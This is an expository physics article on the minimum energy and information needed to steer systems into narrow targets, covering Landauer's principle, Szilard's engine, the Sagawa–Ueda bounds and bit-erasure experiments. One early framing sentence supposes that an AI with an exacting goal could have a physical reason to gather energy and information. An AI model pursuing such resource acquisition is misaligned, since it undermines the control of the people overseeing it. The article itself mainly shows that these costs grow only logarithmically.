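# The thermodynamic and informational costs of steering physical systems toward low-entropy targets

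## Narrow targets, entropy and free energy: the physics the question needs

Steering a physical system means making it end in a small set of states, called the target, from many possible starting points. A refrigerator does this to the air inside it, and a bricklayer does it to a pile of bricks. One target is narrower than another if it contains a smaller share of all the states the system could be in. Thermodynamics, the branch of physics that deals with heat and work, sets a minimum on two resources that steering requires. One is free energy, the portion of a system's energy that can do work at the temperature of the surroundings. The other is information, because a controller without information about the system's state may be unable to push it in the right direction.

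Under some conditions, a controller must use more energy and information to reach a narrower target, but those conditions fail for many ordinary targets. If narrower targets always required more, and the amounts were large, an AI system with an exacting goal would have a physical reason to gather energy and information, whatever the goal was.

### What counts as steering

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without mentioning minds or intentions. Such a system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, even when disturbed along the way. One example is a sealed chamber that holds builders, food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders replace them the next day. Another is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly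 correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program still converges on 1.414. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them a few inches will probably change where they all come to rest.

Flint's definition treats the engine and the object as one system, so a system can qualify without any engine, as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley does. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. For Flint, adding the robot makes a difference of degree, because it widens the range of disturbances the system can absorb.

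This tells us how robust the steering is, but it puts no number on how small the target is. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, had proposed such a number. Rank the possible outcomes by preference, find the chance that an unsteered process would do at least as well as the outcome achieved, and take the logarithm:

bits of optimization = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good)

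*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later comparison of several such measures, gives an example in which someone gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so P is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits.

The score depends heavily on the baseline used to assign the probability. The ball at the bottom scores many bits if the baseline is "anywhere in the valley", but almost none if it is "wherever the ball goes when left alone". Neither baseline is wrong, but only one kind gives a score that corresponds to an energy requirement in joules.

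### Entropy and free energy

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a system's states. For states x with probabilities p(x) it is

S = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

A system that is equally likely to be in any of eight states has an entropy of 3 bits, and a system in a known state has zero entropy. Entropy is in bits when calculated with a base-2 logarithm and in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm. Multiplying nats by Boltzmann's constant k (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) converts them to thermodynamic units (Parrondo, 2023, *Thermodynamics of Information*). One bit is therefore k ln 2, a little under 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

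The mutual information I(X;Y) between two systems X and Y is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X. If the systems are correlated, their joint entropy is less than the sum of their separate entropies by exactly this amount: S(X,Y) = S(X) + S(Y) − I(X;Y).

Free energy is F = E − TS, where E is the system's energy and T the temperature of its surroundings. Its role in costs follows in a few lines. Suppose a controller does work W on a system while heat Q flows in from the surroundings. The system's energy changes by ΔE = Q + W. The surroundings lose entropy Q/T, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that the total entropy not fall, so ΔS − Q/T ≥ 0. Eliminating Q gives

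W ≥ ΔE − TΔS = ΔF

The work must at least equal the rise in free energy, ΔF, and any excess is dissipated as heat. If steering removes entropy and leaves the energy unchanged, the controller must supply work of at least T times the entropy removed. If the energy also falls by more than this amount, ΔF is negative and the controller need not supply any work.

### Why removed entropy has to go somewhere

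The microscopic laws of physics are reversible. Each complete state of an isolated system has one successor and one predecessor, so two different states can never merge into the same one. This seems to rule out steering, which sends many starting states to few final ones. In classical mechanics, the precise form of the constraint is Liouville's theorem, under which a set of states keeps its volume in the space of all positions and momenta as it evolves. *Jaynes on Entropy* uses this to show that a device can reliably take every state fitting description A to some state fitting description B only if B has at least as much volume as A.

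Reversibility constrains only the system as a whole, so one part can still lose entropy if another gains it. Suppose a switch is at 0 or 1 with equal chance, and an operation should leave it at 1. No reversible law acting on the switch alone can do this, because two starting states would lead to the same final state. But suppose the law also acts on a neighbouring particle that has two possible states, a and b, and starts in a. A reversible law can send (0, a) to (1, b) and (1, a) to (1, a). The switch ends at 1 either way, and the particle's final state shows where the switch started. The switch's entropy has fallen by one bit and the particle's has risen by one bit.

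Let the neighbour be a large body at temperature T instead. Such a body takes up entropy by absorbing heat, Q/T for a quantity Q. A random bit holds k ln 2 of entropy, so resetting it means that the body must absorb at least

Q = kT ln 2

which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, roughly room temperature. This is the Landauer limit, after Rolf Landauer, who reached it in 1961 by thinking about computers. Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, states the argument in terms of two kinds of physical variable: the few that encode the data, and the many others in the machine and its environment. When the first kind lose entropy, the second kind must gain as much or more.

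A reversible law keeps the total entropy exactly constant, so the words "or more" have to be explained. Parrondo's explanation is that a system and its surroundings become correlated as they interact, and nobody can track correlations with 10²³ molecules. An observer who adds the entropies of the parts separately gets a larger total, because the sum leaves out the mutual information between them.

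Reeb and Wolf (2013), in *An improved Landauer Principle with finite-size corrections*, made the argument exact. They assumed that the process involves only a system and a reservoir, that the reservoir starts in thermal equilibrium, that the two start uncorrelated, and that they evolve together reversibly. They then proved that the heat released, divided by kT, equals the entropy removed (in nats) plus two terms that are never negative: the correlation built up between system and reservoir, and the free energy gained by the reservoir (also divided by kT). Landauer's bound can fail if any of these assumptions is dropped, and Reeb and Wolf trace some reported violations to setups whose system and reservoir were correlated from the start.

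The philosophers John Earman and John Norton object that Landauer's principle is not independent of the second law, and so cannot be used to defend that law against Maxwell's demon, an imagined being that sorts molecules to get work without expending any. Bennett considers this the objection with the most merit and grants that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. Reeb and Wolf's proof bears on the objection because it does not assume the second law. The dispute matters little for the thermodynamic cost of steering, since the bound is the same on either view.

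Entropy can leave a system without leaving as heat. Bennett mentions randomizing the configuration of something in the environment, and *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes a scheme in which a reservoir of spins takes up the entropy, which uses angular momentum instead of energy. The kT ln 2 energy requirement therefore applies only when the entropy leaves as heat, though that is by far the most common case. Every scheme still needs something orderly that can become less orderly.

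### Three ways to pay

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, Daniel C divides the world into an agent, the subsystem it steers, and everything else. Total entropy cannot fall, so there are three possibilities when the subsystem's entropy drops.

The agent can push the entropy into the environment as waste heat, which is Landauer's case.

An agent can also move the entropy into its own memory. If it measures each particle in a box and then moves it to the left-hand side, the box ends up ordered and the memory holds a record of where each particle started. Reversibility requires the agent to keep these records, because a particle now on the left could have started on either side and the box no longer shows which. A finite memory eventually fills up, and Daniel C treats the blank part as the agent's remaining capacity to steer in this way.

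The remaining possibility is to use information the agent already has. Suppose the agent's memory and the subsystem each have 4 bits of entropy, and 3 of these are shared. The joint entropy is 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 bits. The agent uses its copy to set the shared part of the subsystem to a standard state. The subsystem now has 1 bit, the memory still has 4, nothing is shared, and the joint entropy is still 5. The subsystem's entropy has fallen by 3 bits without releasing heat or creating new records. Bennett describes the same operation in programming terms. If registers x and y hold equal values, the instruction y := y − x sets y to zero. Adding x back would undo this, so the instruction need not release heat.

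The copy helps only if the mechanism uses it. A general-purpose reset that works on either value requires the full amount of work even when the value is known, and it does not lower the bit's entropy. Bennett compares this to letting a gas expand freely, without extracting any work, and then doing work to compress it again.

The second and third possibilities are closely related. Daniel C points out that measuring and steering in one step can be split into two steps, first copying information about the subsystem and then using it to steer. On that reading, measurement acquires mutual information, a resource that steering uses up.

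Defining entropy by a probability distribution leaves open whose uncertainty it describes. An observer who changes her mind about what is in the agent's memory surely does not change how much the agent can do. Daniel C answers with algorithmic thermodynamics, which measures a state's entropy by the length of the shortest program that would generate it, rather than by the spread of a distribution. A memory full of records that follow a hidden pattern is then less full than it looks, because the agent could in principle compress them and free the space. An observer who learns something about the memory also changes physically, because her brain now shares information with it that she could use.

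### The logarithmic rule

How much does the minimum rise as the target narrows? The simplest case is a single particle in a box of volume V at temperature T, which the controller wants to confine to a fraction f of the volume. One particle behaves as a gas with pressure kT/V, and a piston that squeezes it slowly from V down to fV does work

W = ∫ (kT/V′) dV′ = kT ln(1/f)

with the integral running from fV to V. The entropy route gives the same result. Confinement lowers the particle's entropy by k ln(1/f) and leaves its average energy unchanged, so ΔF is kT ln(1/f), and no method that starts without knowledge of the particle's position can do better.

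The minimum energy needed to steer a system into a target grows only logarithmically as the target narrows. Halving the target adds one bit. Making it 1,000 times narrower adds about 10 bits, or 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at 300 K, and the next factor of 1,000 adds the same amount again. Confining a particle from a litre to a cubic nanometre narrows the target by a factor of 10²⁴. This requires a minimum of about 80 bits, which at 300 K is less than the energy of one photon of red light.

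Confining N independent particles, each to a fraction f of its possibilities, takes N times the minimum work of confining one, because the joint target is a fraction f^N of the joint possibilities. The minimum work therefore grows only logarithmically with the precision required of each particle, but in direct proportion to the number of particles.

Boxes with equal volumes are a special case. In general some states have lower energy than others, and a system left alone is more likely to be in them. If p is the chance of finding the system in the target at thermal equilibrium, then the least work that takes it from equilibrium into the target is

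W = kT ln(1/p)

If the unsteered baseline is thermal equilibrium, each bit of optimization, by Yudkowsky's measure, requires at least kT ln 2 of energy. With any other baseline, the bits may fairly measure how impressive a result is, but they cannot be converted to joules at that rate.

### Bits of arrangement and bits of heat

Most targets that people care about concern the arrangement of large objects, such as which brick goes where or which files are on a disk. Each arrangement is compatible with an enormous number of microscopic states, since the atoms in a brick can vibrate without the brick moving. The total entropy is therefore the sum of two terms of very different sizes, the entropy of the arrangement and the average microscopic entropy that remains once the arrangement is fixed.

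Freezing 18 grams of water, a little over a tablespoon, releases about 6,010 joules of heat at 273 K. Dividing the heat by the temperature gives an entropy drop of 22 joules per kelvin, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ bits. To make the ice, a freezer in a 300 K kitchen must release at least 300 × 22 = 6,600 joules of heat into the room. The water supplies 6,010 of those, so the motor must supply at least 590. Putting a billion random memory cells into one chosen pattern removes a billion bits of entropy, which takes about 3 × 10⁻¹² joules of work at the Landauer limit. The ice therefore needs about 200 trillion times as much work as the pattern, although most people would call the pattern the greater feat of steering.

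Building a house also takes far more energy than the minimum needed to put its bricks in the right order. Ten thousand numbered bricks can be arranged in 10,000! different orders, so choosing one order takes about 118,000 bits, which corresponds to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules at the Landauer limit. Lifting one two-kilogram brick by a metre takes about 20 joules.

The minimum also increases with uncertainty about the system's starting state, but it does not depend on how far that state is from the target. If the controller knows which pattern a disk holds and has to replace it with another specific pattern, the entropy is zero before and after, so the minimum is zero too, however different the patterns are. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) similarly notes that the ability to limit a system's entropy is necessary for controlling it, but not sufficient. For example,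 a disk full of zeros has as little entropy as a disk with the right program on it.

A target state also need not have low entropy. Melting the ice raises its entropy by 2.3 × 10²⁴ bits, yet at room temperature the equilibrium probability of finding the water liquid is indistinguishable from 1. The logarithm in the rule is therefore effectively zero, and the only steering needed is to leave the glass on the table. On a cold enough night, a puddle with the same amount of water freezes without a freezer. Its entropy falls by the same amount without anyone doing work, because the heat it releases raises the air's entropy by more than the water's entropy falls.

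A marble in a bowl is the simplest case of a narrow target that needs no controller. It can start anywhere on the sides and will end at the bottom, even if someone nudges it on the way. This makes it an optimizing system by Flint's definition. *Defining optimization* notes that most attempted definitions would include it, though people tend to be interested only in surprising outcomes. Friction transfers the entropy lost from the marble's position to the bowl and the air as heat, without anyone having to measure anything. Likewise, in Touchette and Lloyd's theory, a controller needs information to reduce entropy if its actions only shuffle states, but not if it can use dissipative actions, which map many states to few.

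A five-gram marble that starts five centimetres above the bottom of the bowl dissipates 2.5 millijoules of its own potential energy as it settles there. If it could have been anywhere within ten centimetres of the centre and ends within a tenth of a millimetre, its target is a millionth of the original area. The logarithmic rule gives 20 bits for this narrowing, or 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and the marble dissipates about 4 × 10¹⁶ times that. Lifting it back to its starting height for another run takes 2.5 millijoules, whether the target is a centimetre across or a tenth of a millimetre.

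## A one-molecule engine: what a measurement is worth and what erasing its record costs

A marble settles at the bottom of a bowl without being measured, but a gas molecule never settles. To confine the molecule to the left half of a box, a controller must either compress the gas with a piston, which takes at least kT ln 2 of work, or measure the molecule's position and act on the result. If measurement required no free energy, a controller could order the gas without supplying any, and the second law would fail.

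### Maxwell's demon

James Clerk Maxwell raised this possibility in 1867. He imagined a box of gas divided by a wall, with both sides initially at the same temperature, and a tiny being that could open and close a hole in the wall. As Sagawa and Ueda (2011) describe it in *Information Thermodynamics*, the being opens the hole only for faster-than-average molecules coming from the right and slower-than-average ones coming from the left. The left side grows hotter and the right side colder, and this temperature difference can drive an engine. The being, which William Thomson later named Maxwell's demon, seems to get work out of a gas that started at a single temperature.

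The demon is a feedback controller because it measures the system and acts on the result. A thermostat is too, but it responds to an average over a vast number of molecules, while the demon responds to the thermal motion of each one.

### Szilard's cycle

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the demon's job to one molecule and one measurement with two possible results. The molecule is in a box of volume V, in contact with surroundings at temperature T. The controller slides a partition into the middle, which ideally takes no work and leaves the molecule on the left or the right with equal probability. The controller then measures which side the molecule is on and stores the result in a one-bit memory that started at 0.

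The partition now serves as a piston. If the molecule is on the left, the controller lets the partition move to the right end of the box, and if the molecule is on the right, to the left end. The gas expands slowly from V/2 to V and does kT ln 2 of work, as much as a piston would need to do to compress it back to V/2. This work could lift a tiny weight. The molecule's average energy stays the same, so all of the work comes from heat the gas draws from the surroundings. The molecule can again be anywhere in the box.

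But the memory now holds a random bit. By the Landauer limit, resetting it to 0 takes at least kT ln 2 of work, so the full cycle yields no net work.

The table shows the entropy in bits for an ideal engine. The molecule's entry covers only which half of the box it is in, and the surroundings' entry is the change since the start. The total is the sum of the three entropies minus the information that the molecule and memory share.

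| After this step | Molecule | Memory | Shared | Surroundings | Total | Work gained so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the partition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Measure the side | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Let the gas expand | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | kT ln 2 |
| Reset the memory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The measurement adds one bit of entropy to the memory without changing the total, because the new bit duplicates one that the molecule already had. The expansion uses up this shared bit. Once the molecule can be anywhere, the record is no longer correlated with its position, and the surroundings have lost one bit of entropy as heat.

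A controller with spare memory can put off the reset by storing each new result in a fresh cell, gaining kT ln 2 of work per cycle until it runs out of blank cells. Lifting a two-kilogram brick by a metre at 300 K would take about 7 × 10²¹ cycles and as many blank bits, roughly 850 billion gigabytes. The blank memory acts as fuel, and erasing it for reuse would take at least as much work as the engine had delivered.

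The controller can use the same measurement to steer the molecule instead of extracting work. Sagawa and Ueda (2009), in *Generalized Jarzynski Equality under Nonequilibrium Feedback Control*, describe a version in which the controller slides the half-box to the left if it finds the molecule on the right. The volume stays at V/2, so this takes no net work, and the molecule ends up on the left wherever it began. The measurement saves the kT ln 2 of work that a piston would need, but resetting the record takes the same amount.

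### Which step has to pay

Szilard thought that the measurement itself must produce entropy. Léon Brillouin later argued, from a specific model of measurement, that measuring takes more than kT ln 2 of work. Both attributed the demon's failure to the measurement.

In 1961 Landauer attributed the cost to a different step, erasure, and in 1982 Bennett applied this idea to the demon in what became the standard account. He modeled a memory that could record the molecule's position without any work. This is possible because writing to a blank memory is reversible. "Left, blank" becomes "left, 0" and "right, blank" becomes "right, 1", so different starting states lead to different outcomes. Erasure is irreversible because it sends both 0 and 1 to 0.

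It holds for memories whose two states have equal free energy. Sagawa and Ueda give limits for the general case. Let H be the entropy of the measurement results and I the mutual information between the results and the system, both in nats, and let ΔF_M be the average rise in the memory's free energy when it takes on a record. Then

W_measure ≥ ΔF_M − kT H + kT I

W_erase ≥ −ΔF_M + kT H

and adding the two gives

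W_measure + W_erase ≥ kT I

Suppose the memory is itself a particle in a box, and the compartment for 1 is a quarter the size of the compartment for 0. Writing a 1 then compresses the particle fourfold, which takes kT ln 4 of work. Half of all records are 1s, so ΔF_M is kT ln 2. For an error-free measurement, H and I are both ln 2, so the measurement takes at least kT ln 2 of work and the minimum for erasure is zero, as Szilard would have expected. With equal compartments, the minimum is zero for measurement and kT ln 2 for erasure, as in Bennett's account. The minimum work for each step depends on the design of the memory, but the two steps together take at least kT I in any design.

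### What a faulty measurement is worth

Real measurements make mistakes. For a system that starts in equilibrium with surroundings at a single temperature, the Sagawa–Ueda inequality limits the average work that a controller can extract with the help of a measurement:

W_extracted ≤ −ΔF + kT I

Here −ΔF is the drop in the system's free energy, which is the most work the ordinary second law would let us extract. Each nat of mutual information raises that limit by kT. For a controller that supplies work W, the rule becomes W ≥ ΔF − kT I. Confining a molecule to a fraction f of its box therefore takes at least kT ln(1/f) of work, minus kT for every nat the controller has learned about the molecule's position.

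Sagawa and Ueda derive the inequality from an exact equation. The average of exp(−(W − ΔF)/kT − I) over many runs is 1, where W is the work done on the system in a single run and I is the information gained in that run. The inequality follows because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. In Szilard's ideal engine, W is −kT ln 2, ΔF is zero and I is ln 2, so the exponent is zero in every run.

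Now let the measurement in Szilard's engine report the wrong side 10% of the time. The mutual information is

I = ln 2 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.368 nats

or 0.53 bits, so the most work the engine can deliver is 0.368 kT per cycle. An error rate of one in ten has removed almost half the value of the measurement.

To get this much, the controller has to stop the partition when the side that supposedly holds the molecule fills 90% of the box, and then pull the partition out. Pushing it all the way to the end would, one time in ten, compress the molecule's space toward zero, which takes unlimited work. When the measurement is right, the molecule's space grows from 50% to 90% of the box and the engine gains kT ln 1.8, or 0.588 kT. When it is wrong, the space shrinks from 50% to 10% and the engine loses kT ln 5, or 1.609 kT. The average is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 kT, exactly the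 limit. A controller designed for a 99% accurate instrument would stop at 99% and average only 0.224 kT, and one designed for 99.9% accuracy would average almost nothing.

The memory still holds a full bit because 0 and 1 remain equally likely, and erasing it takes 0.693 kT of work if the compartments are equal. The lower limit on the work needed for the measuring step is now −0.325 kT. It is negative because the errors add randomness to the memory, and an ideal device could extract work as this randomness entered. A device that doesn't extract this work loses 0.325 kT in every complete cycle.

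### Two engines in the laboratory

In *Information heat engine*, Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) used a pair of polystyrene beads, each 287 nanometres across, in a water-based solution. A linker molecule pinned the pair to a glass surface at one point, and thermal motion made the beads rotate. Electric fields gave the beads an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, with barriers about 3 kT high and a climb of about 1.1 kT per full turn. Left alone, the beads hopped down more often than up.

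Every 44 milliseconds the system read the beads' angle from a camera image. If the angle lay in a chosen region, a computer inverted the landscape 1.1 milliseconds later, so that the beads tended to drop into the next well up. The beads climbed the staircase, gaining on average 0.062 kT more free energy per cycle than the switching had supplied as work. They were in the region in 5.9% of the readings, so each reading provided an average of 0.22 nats of information, and the engine achieved 28% of the excess free energy gain that the inequality allows. Sagawa and Ueda attribute the shortfall to the landscape changing suddenly instead of slowly and to the controller not using readings outside the region.

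The information was also useful only briefly. The beads took about 10 milliseconds to settle in a well, and when the experimenters lengthened the delay beyond that, the beads went back down the stairs. Toyabe and colleagues did not count the energy used by the camera and computer, which was far greater than the gain.

Four years later, *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (Koski, Maisi and colleagues, 2014) reported an engine that got much closer to the limit. The engine used an extra electron in place of the molecule. The electron could tunnel between two small metal islands at about 0.1 K, and a transistor detected which island it was on. The controller used a gate voltage instead of a partition. It quickly changed the voltage so that leaving the occupied island would take energy, then slowly brought the voltage back. During the slow return, the electron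 sometimes absorbed heat and hopped to the higher-energy island, and the engine gained this heat as work.

Over 2,944 cycles the engine extracted an average of 0.75 kT ln 2. The average was about 0.9 kT ln 2 in cycles where the voltage moved the right way. In the rest, the electron ended up in the high-energy state and dissipated the energy difference. Koski and colleagues put the average loss without any measurement, when half the responses would be wrong, at 1.55 kT ln 2. These figures imply that each wrong response lost about 4 kT ln 2 on average and that about 3% of responses were wrong. A 3% error rate limits the average extracted to about 0.8 kT ln 2, so errors account for most of the shortfall from kT ln 2. *Thermodynamics in Single-Electron Circuits and Superconducting Qubits* (2018), a review, reports that a relation including the mutual information held to within 8% in single-electron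 experiments.

### Counting information when readings overlap

The beads had time to settle before each new reading. If a controller measures faster than the system settles, its readings partly repeat earlier information, and there are several ways to count the new information. Each gives a valid upper limit on the work that can be extracted. The tightest limit is the most useful, because a loose one overstates how much work the measurements make possible.

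*Transfer entropy* counts the information each reading adds to the entire record of earlier ones. The *unavailable-information* limit is the entropy of the record minus a part that feedback cannot exploit. Experimenters find that part by replaying the control sequence backwards without feedback and measuring how often the readings recur in reverse order. The *Markovian* count ignores the history and takes the mutual information between the system and the current control setting just after a reading, minus its value just before.

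Ruiz-Pino and Prados (2026), in *Entropic balance with feedback control*, proved that for systems with negligible inertia, the Markovian limit is at least as tight as the transfer-entropy limit. They also showed that the unavailable-information limit equals the work actually extracted when measurements are error-free, there is no outside driving force, and the record contains the full measured positions.

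A later experiment, reported by Ruiz-Pino, Bellon and Prados (2026) in *When trajectory-based bounds fail*, added inertia and noise. It used a tiny springy beam that thermal motion moves by about a nanometre. At regular intervals, the controller measured which side of centre the beam was on and shifted the beam's resting point to that side, which lowered its energy and extracted work. The instrument could locate the beam to within a thousandth of its thermal motion, so the experimenters could add any amount of artificial noise.

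None of the three limits was always the tightest. The unavailable-information limit was tightest when readings were almost perfect, but it loosened fastest as noise grew, and the Markovian limit was then tightest over a broad range. The Markovian limit reached zero close to the noise level at which the engine stopped producing work. Noise degrades the statistics of long sequences more than the correlation between one reading and the present state, so with a poor sensor the simplest limit, which uses only that correlation, is often the most accurate guide to what feedback can save.

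### Norton's objection

The energy accounting for Szilard's engine includes kT ln 2 for resetting a random bit. John Norton, one of the two philosophers who questioned whether Landauer's principle is independent of the second law, argued in Inference (2019) that nobody has shown that the reset requires this energy.

Norton holds that the standard derivations misuse Boltzmann's formula, S = k ln W. The probability W in that formula is the fraction of its time a system spends in a state as it wanders among all the states open to it. A memory cell that wandered between 0 and 1 would be useless for storing data. The probability of one half that the derivations assign to each value describes what a user expects to find, or how often each value comes up. Norton concludes that a cell with an unknown bit has the same thermodynamic entropy as a cell set to 0, and that resetting it only changes which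 state it occupies. The k ln 2 comes from choosing the usual procedure, which begins by lowering the barrier between 0 and 1 and letting the bit wander.

He also objects that the derivations ignore fluctuations. A perfectly reversible process keeps total entropy constant, so by Boltzmann's formula its first and last stages are equally probable, and on a molecular scale the system will drift back and forth between them. A piston light enough to be in balance with a single molecule, for example, would fluctuate about as much as the molecule does. To make the last stage more probable than the first by a factor r, the process must create entropy of at least k ln r. Odds of 20 to 1 require 3k for each step of a procedure, over four times the k ln 2 in Landauer's principle.

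Jordan and Manikandan (2019), in *Some Like It Hot*, reply that erasure in Landauer's sense means one operation that works whatever the memory holds. An operator who instead chooses an operation to suit the bit's actual state must know that state, so the operator's own memory still contains the data. To reset a particle that may be in any one of N wells, they propose lowering the barriers, pushing the particle slowly to the leftmost well, raising the barriers and slowly removing the push. The minimum work is kT ln N, and they maintain that a slow enough process can reach it because an outside force does the compressing, without waiting for a favorable fluctuation.

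Norton answers that this describes how familiar computers work but does not prove that every device must work that way. The outside force fluctuates too, because the electric fields and circuits that produce it have thermal noise.

Jordan and Manikandan have the better case on the first point. Reeb and Wolf's proof sets a lower bound on the average heat released when one fixed operation acts on many memories, half holding 0 and half holding 1. The proof requires the operation to be the same for both values, which is the condition Jordan and Manikandan insist on, but it does not require any single memory to have an entropy of k ln 2.

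The proof sets a lower limit without showing that a device can reach it, so it leaves the dispute about fluctuations open. *Landauer's Principle* (2016), an online notebook entry by a writer who also doubts the standard derivations, identifies a gap in Norton's argument. Equally probable stages need not occur in random order. A clock's hand, for example, spends equal time at every position but passes through them in sequence. Norton rejects a similar idea, a heavy piston that coasts slowly forward, because such a piston is far from thermal equilibrium. But a coasting piston need not dissipate its energy, and someone could in principle recover that energy. The experiments with laboratory engines cannot settle the matter because neither counted the entropy created in the control equipment.

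If Jordan and Manikandan are right, a slow controller can approach the thermodynamic minimums given so far, which depend on how narrow the target is and how much the controller already knows. If Norton is right, the entropy created by steering on a molecular scale depends mainly on reliability and the number of steps. Odds of a million to one in favor of success require about 14k of entropy per step, or 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat at 300 K, even when the target is half the box. This entropy also grows only logarithmically, and each tenfold improvement in the odds adds 2.3k.

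## Resetting one bit and cooling to a pure state: the cost as the target shrinks to a point

Each cycle of Szilard's engine ends with the reset of a one-bit memory. This is about the simplest steering task, because the system starts in one of two states and the target is one of them. Since 2012, several laboratories have measured how much work a reset takes and how that work changes when the reset has to be reliable or quick.

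### A particle in a double well

The usual laboratory bit is a microscopic particle in an energy landscape with two dips, or wells, separated by a barrier. The particle represents 0 in the left well and 1 in the right. A high barrier preserves the bit because thermal motion rarely carries the particle over it. To reset the bit to 0, the experimenters lower the barrier, tilt the landscape to the left, raise the barrier again and remove the tilt, much as Jordan and Manikandan propose.

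The first test appeared in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a full account. A laser beam jumped rapidly between two points about a micrometre apart, creating two wells for a silica bead two micrometres across in water. At full power the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance. The experimenters lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT over one second, then moved the water cell at a steadily increasing speed so that drag pushed the bead to the left. After 5 to 40 seconds, they stopped the cell and restored the barrier.

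The heat involved is around 10⁻²¹ joules, far too small to measure with a thermometer, so Bérut and colleagues calculated it from the bead's recorded path, multiplying the drag force by the distance moved at each step. For each reset duration, they looked for the weakest push that left the bead in the correct well at least 95% of the time. Longer resets released less heat, and a curve fitted to the results levels off at 0.72 kT, close to the Landauer limit of 0.693 kT.

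This was only an approximate test of the limit for a perfect reset. Some beads escaped as the barrier rose, so the final success rate never exceeded about 95%. The 0.72 kT average also covers only the successful runs, since including the failures would have lowered it.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, prevented these escapes with a barrier of 13 kT. A computer created virtual wells by locating a 200-nanometre particle with a camera every 10 milliseconds and applying a voltage to push it as the chosen potential would. The wells were five micrometres apart, and the particle takes about 15 seconds to diffuse that far. As the cycles grew longer, the average work approached 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

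They also ran a control experiment in which they lowered and raised the barrier without tilting the landscape. The particle ended in either well at random, and the work approached 0.05 ± 0.03 kT for long cycles. Moving the barrier therefore took almost no work, so nearly all the work in the resets came from reducing two possible states to one.

The most precise of these measurements used a cantilever, a tiny springy beam, in place of the particle. Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, reset it 2,000 times without a failure. Each reset lasted about 0.65 seconds, and the average work was 0.702 ± 0.006 kT. The kT ln 2 limit applies only to averages. In Jun and colleagues' trap, thermal motion sometimes helped with the reset, and single resets then took less than that.

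None of these experiments included the energy used by the lasers, cameras and computers. They confirm the limit for the memory itself but do not resolve Norton's objection, which also concerns fluctuations in the equipment.

### What reliability adds

A reset that fails with probability ε leaves some uncertainty about the bit. The entropy that remains, in nats, is

h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

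The reset has removed only the difference between ln 2 and h(ε), so the minimum heat is

Q = kT [ln 2 − h(ε)]

One case from Bérut and colleagues tests this formula at a success rate well below 100%. In a 40-second reset with too weak a push, the bead ended up in the correct well only about 80% of the time. The formula gives a minimum of 0.19 kT, and the measured average over all runs was 0.26 kT.

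| Failure rate | Minimum heat | Share of the full limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.193 kT | 28% |
| 10% | 0.368 kT | 53% |
| 1% | 0.637 kT | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.685 kT | 99% |
| 0.0001% | 0.693 kT | 99.998% |

Most of the energy goes into making the reset moderately reliable. Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% adds 0.27 kT, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% adds 0.05 kT. Eliminating the remaining failures adds less than 0.01 kT, because a bit that is right 99.9% of the time has almost no entropy left to remove.

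Resetting a billion-cell memory with a 0.1% failure rate per cell leaves about a million cells wrong. Lowering the failure rate to one in a trillion would usually leave none wrong and would raise the minimum heat by only about 1%. On Norton's account, though, the minimum heat would rise much more.

### What speed adds

These minimums apply to very slow resets. A faster reset releases more heat because of friction. Dragging a bead through water takes a force proportional to its speed. If γ is the friction coefficient and the bead travels a distance d in time τ, the force is γd/τ and the work against friction is γd²/τ, so halving the time doubles this work.

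Bérut and colleagues' results fit this pattern, with an excess of 8.15 kT divided by the duration in seconds. A 10-second reset releases about 0.8 kT more heat than the limit, which more than doubles the total. Getting within 10% of the limit would take about two minutes. For this bead, shortening the reset by a few seconds adds far more heat than reducing the failure rate from 1% to one in a million.

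For a particle whose motion is dominated by friction, the smallest possible excess is

W_excess = γD²/τ

where D is the Wasserstein distance between the starting and final probability distributions. To find it, imagine the starting distribution as a pile of sand and rearrange it into the final one, moving the grains as little as possible. D is the root-mean-square distance the grains travel.

In *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport*, Oikawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) reached this minimum in the laboratory. They trapped a half-micrometre particle with a scanning laser that could produce almost any landscape. They first moved the particle 300 nanometres while halving the spread of its positions, and the work matched the theoretical minimum within the error bars. The best method moves every part of the distribution at a constant speed. When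 they used two different speeds along the same route, the excess still fell as 1/τ but stayed above the minimum. They then reset a bit in the same way and confirmed that the Wasserstein distance determines the excess.

Suppose the two wells are narrow compared with the distance d between them. A reset with failure rate ε has to move a share 1/2 − ε of the probability from one well to the other, so D² is (1/2 − ε)d². When time is limited, lowering the failure rate from 1% to zero therefore raises the excess by only about 2%, provided that the controller can shape the landscape freely.

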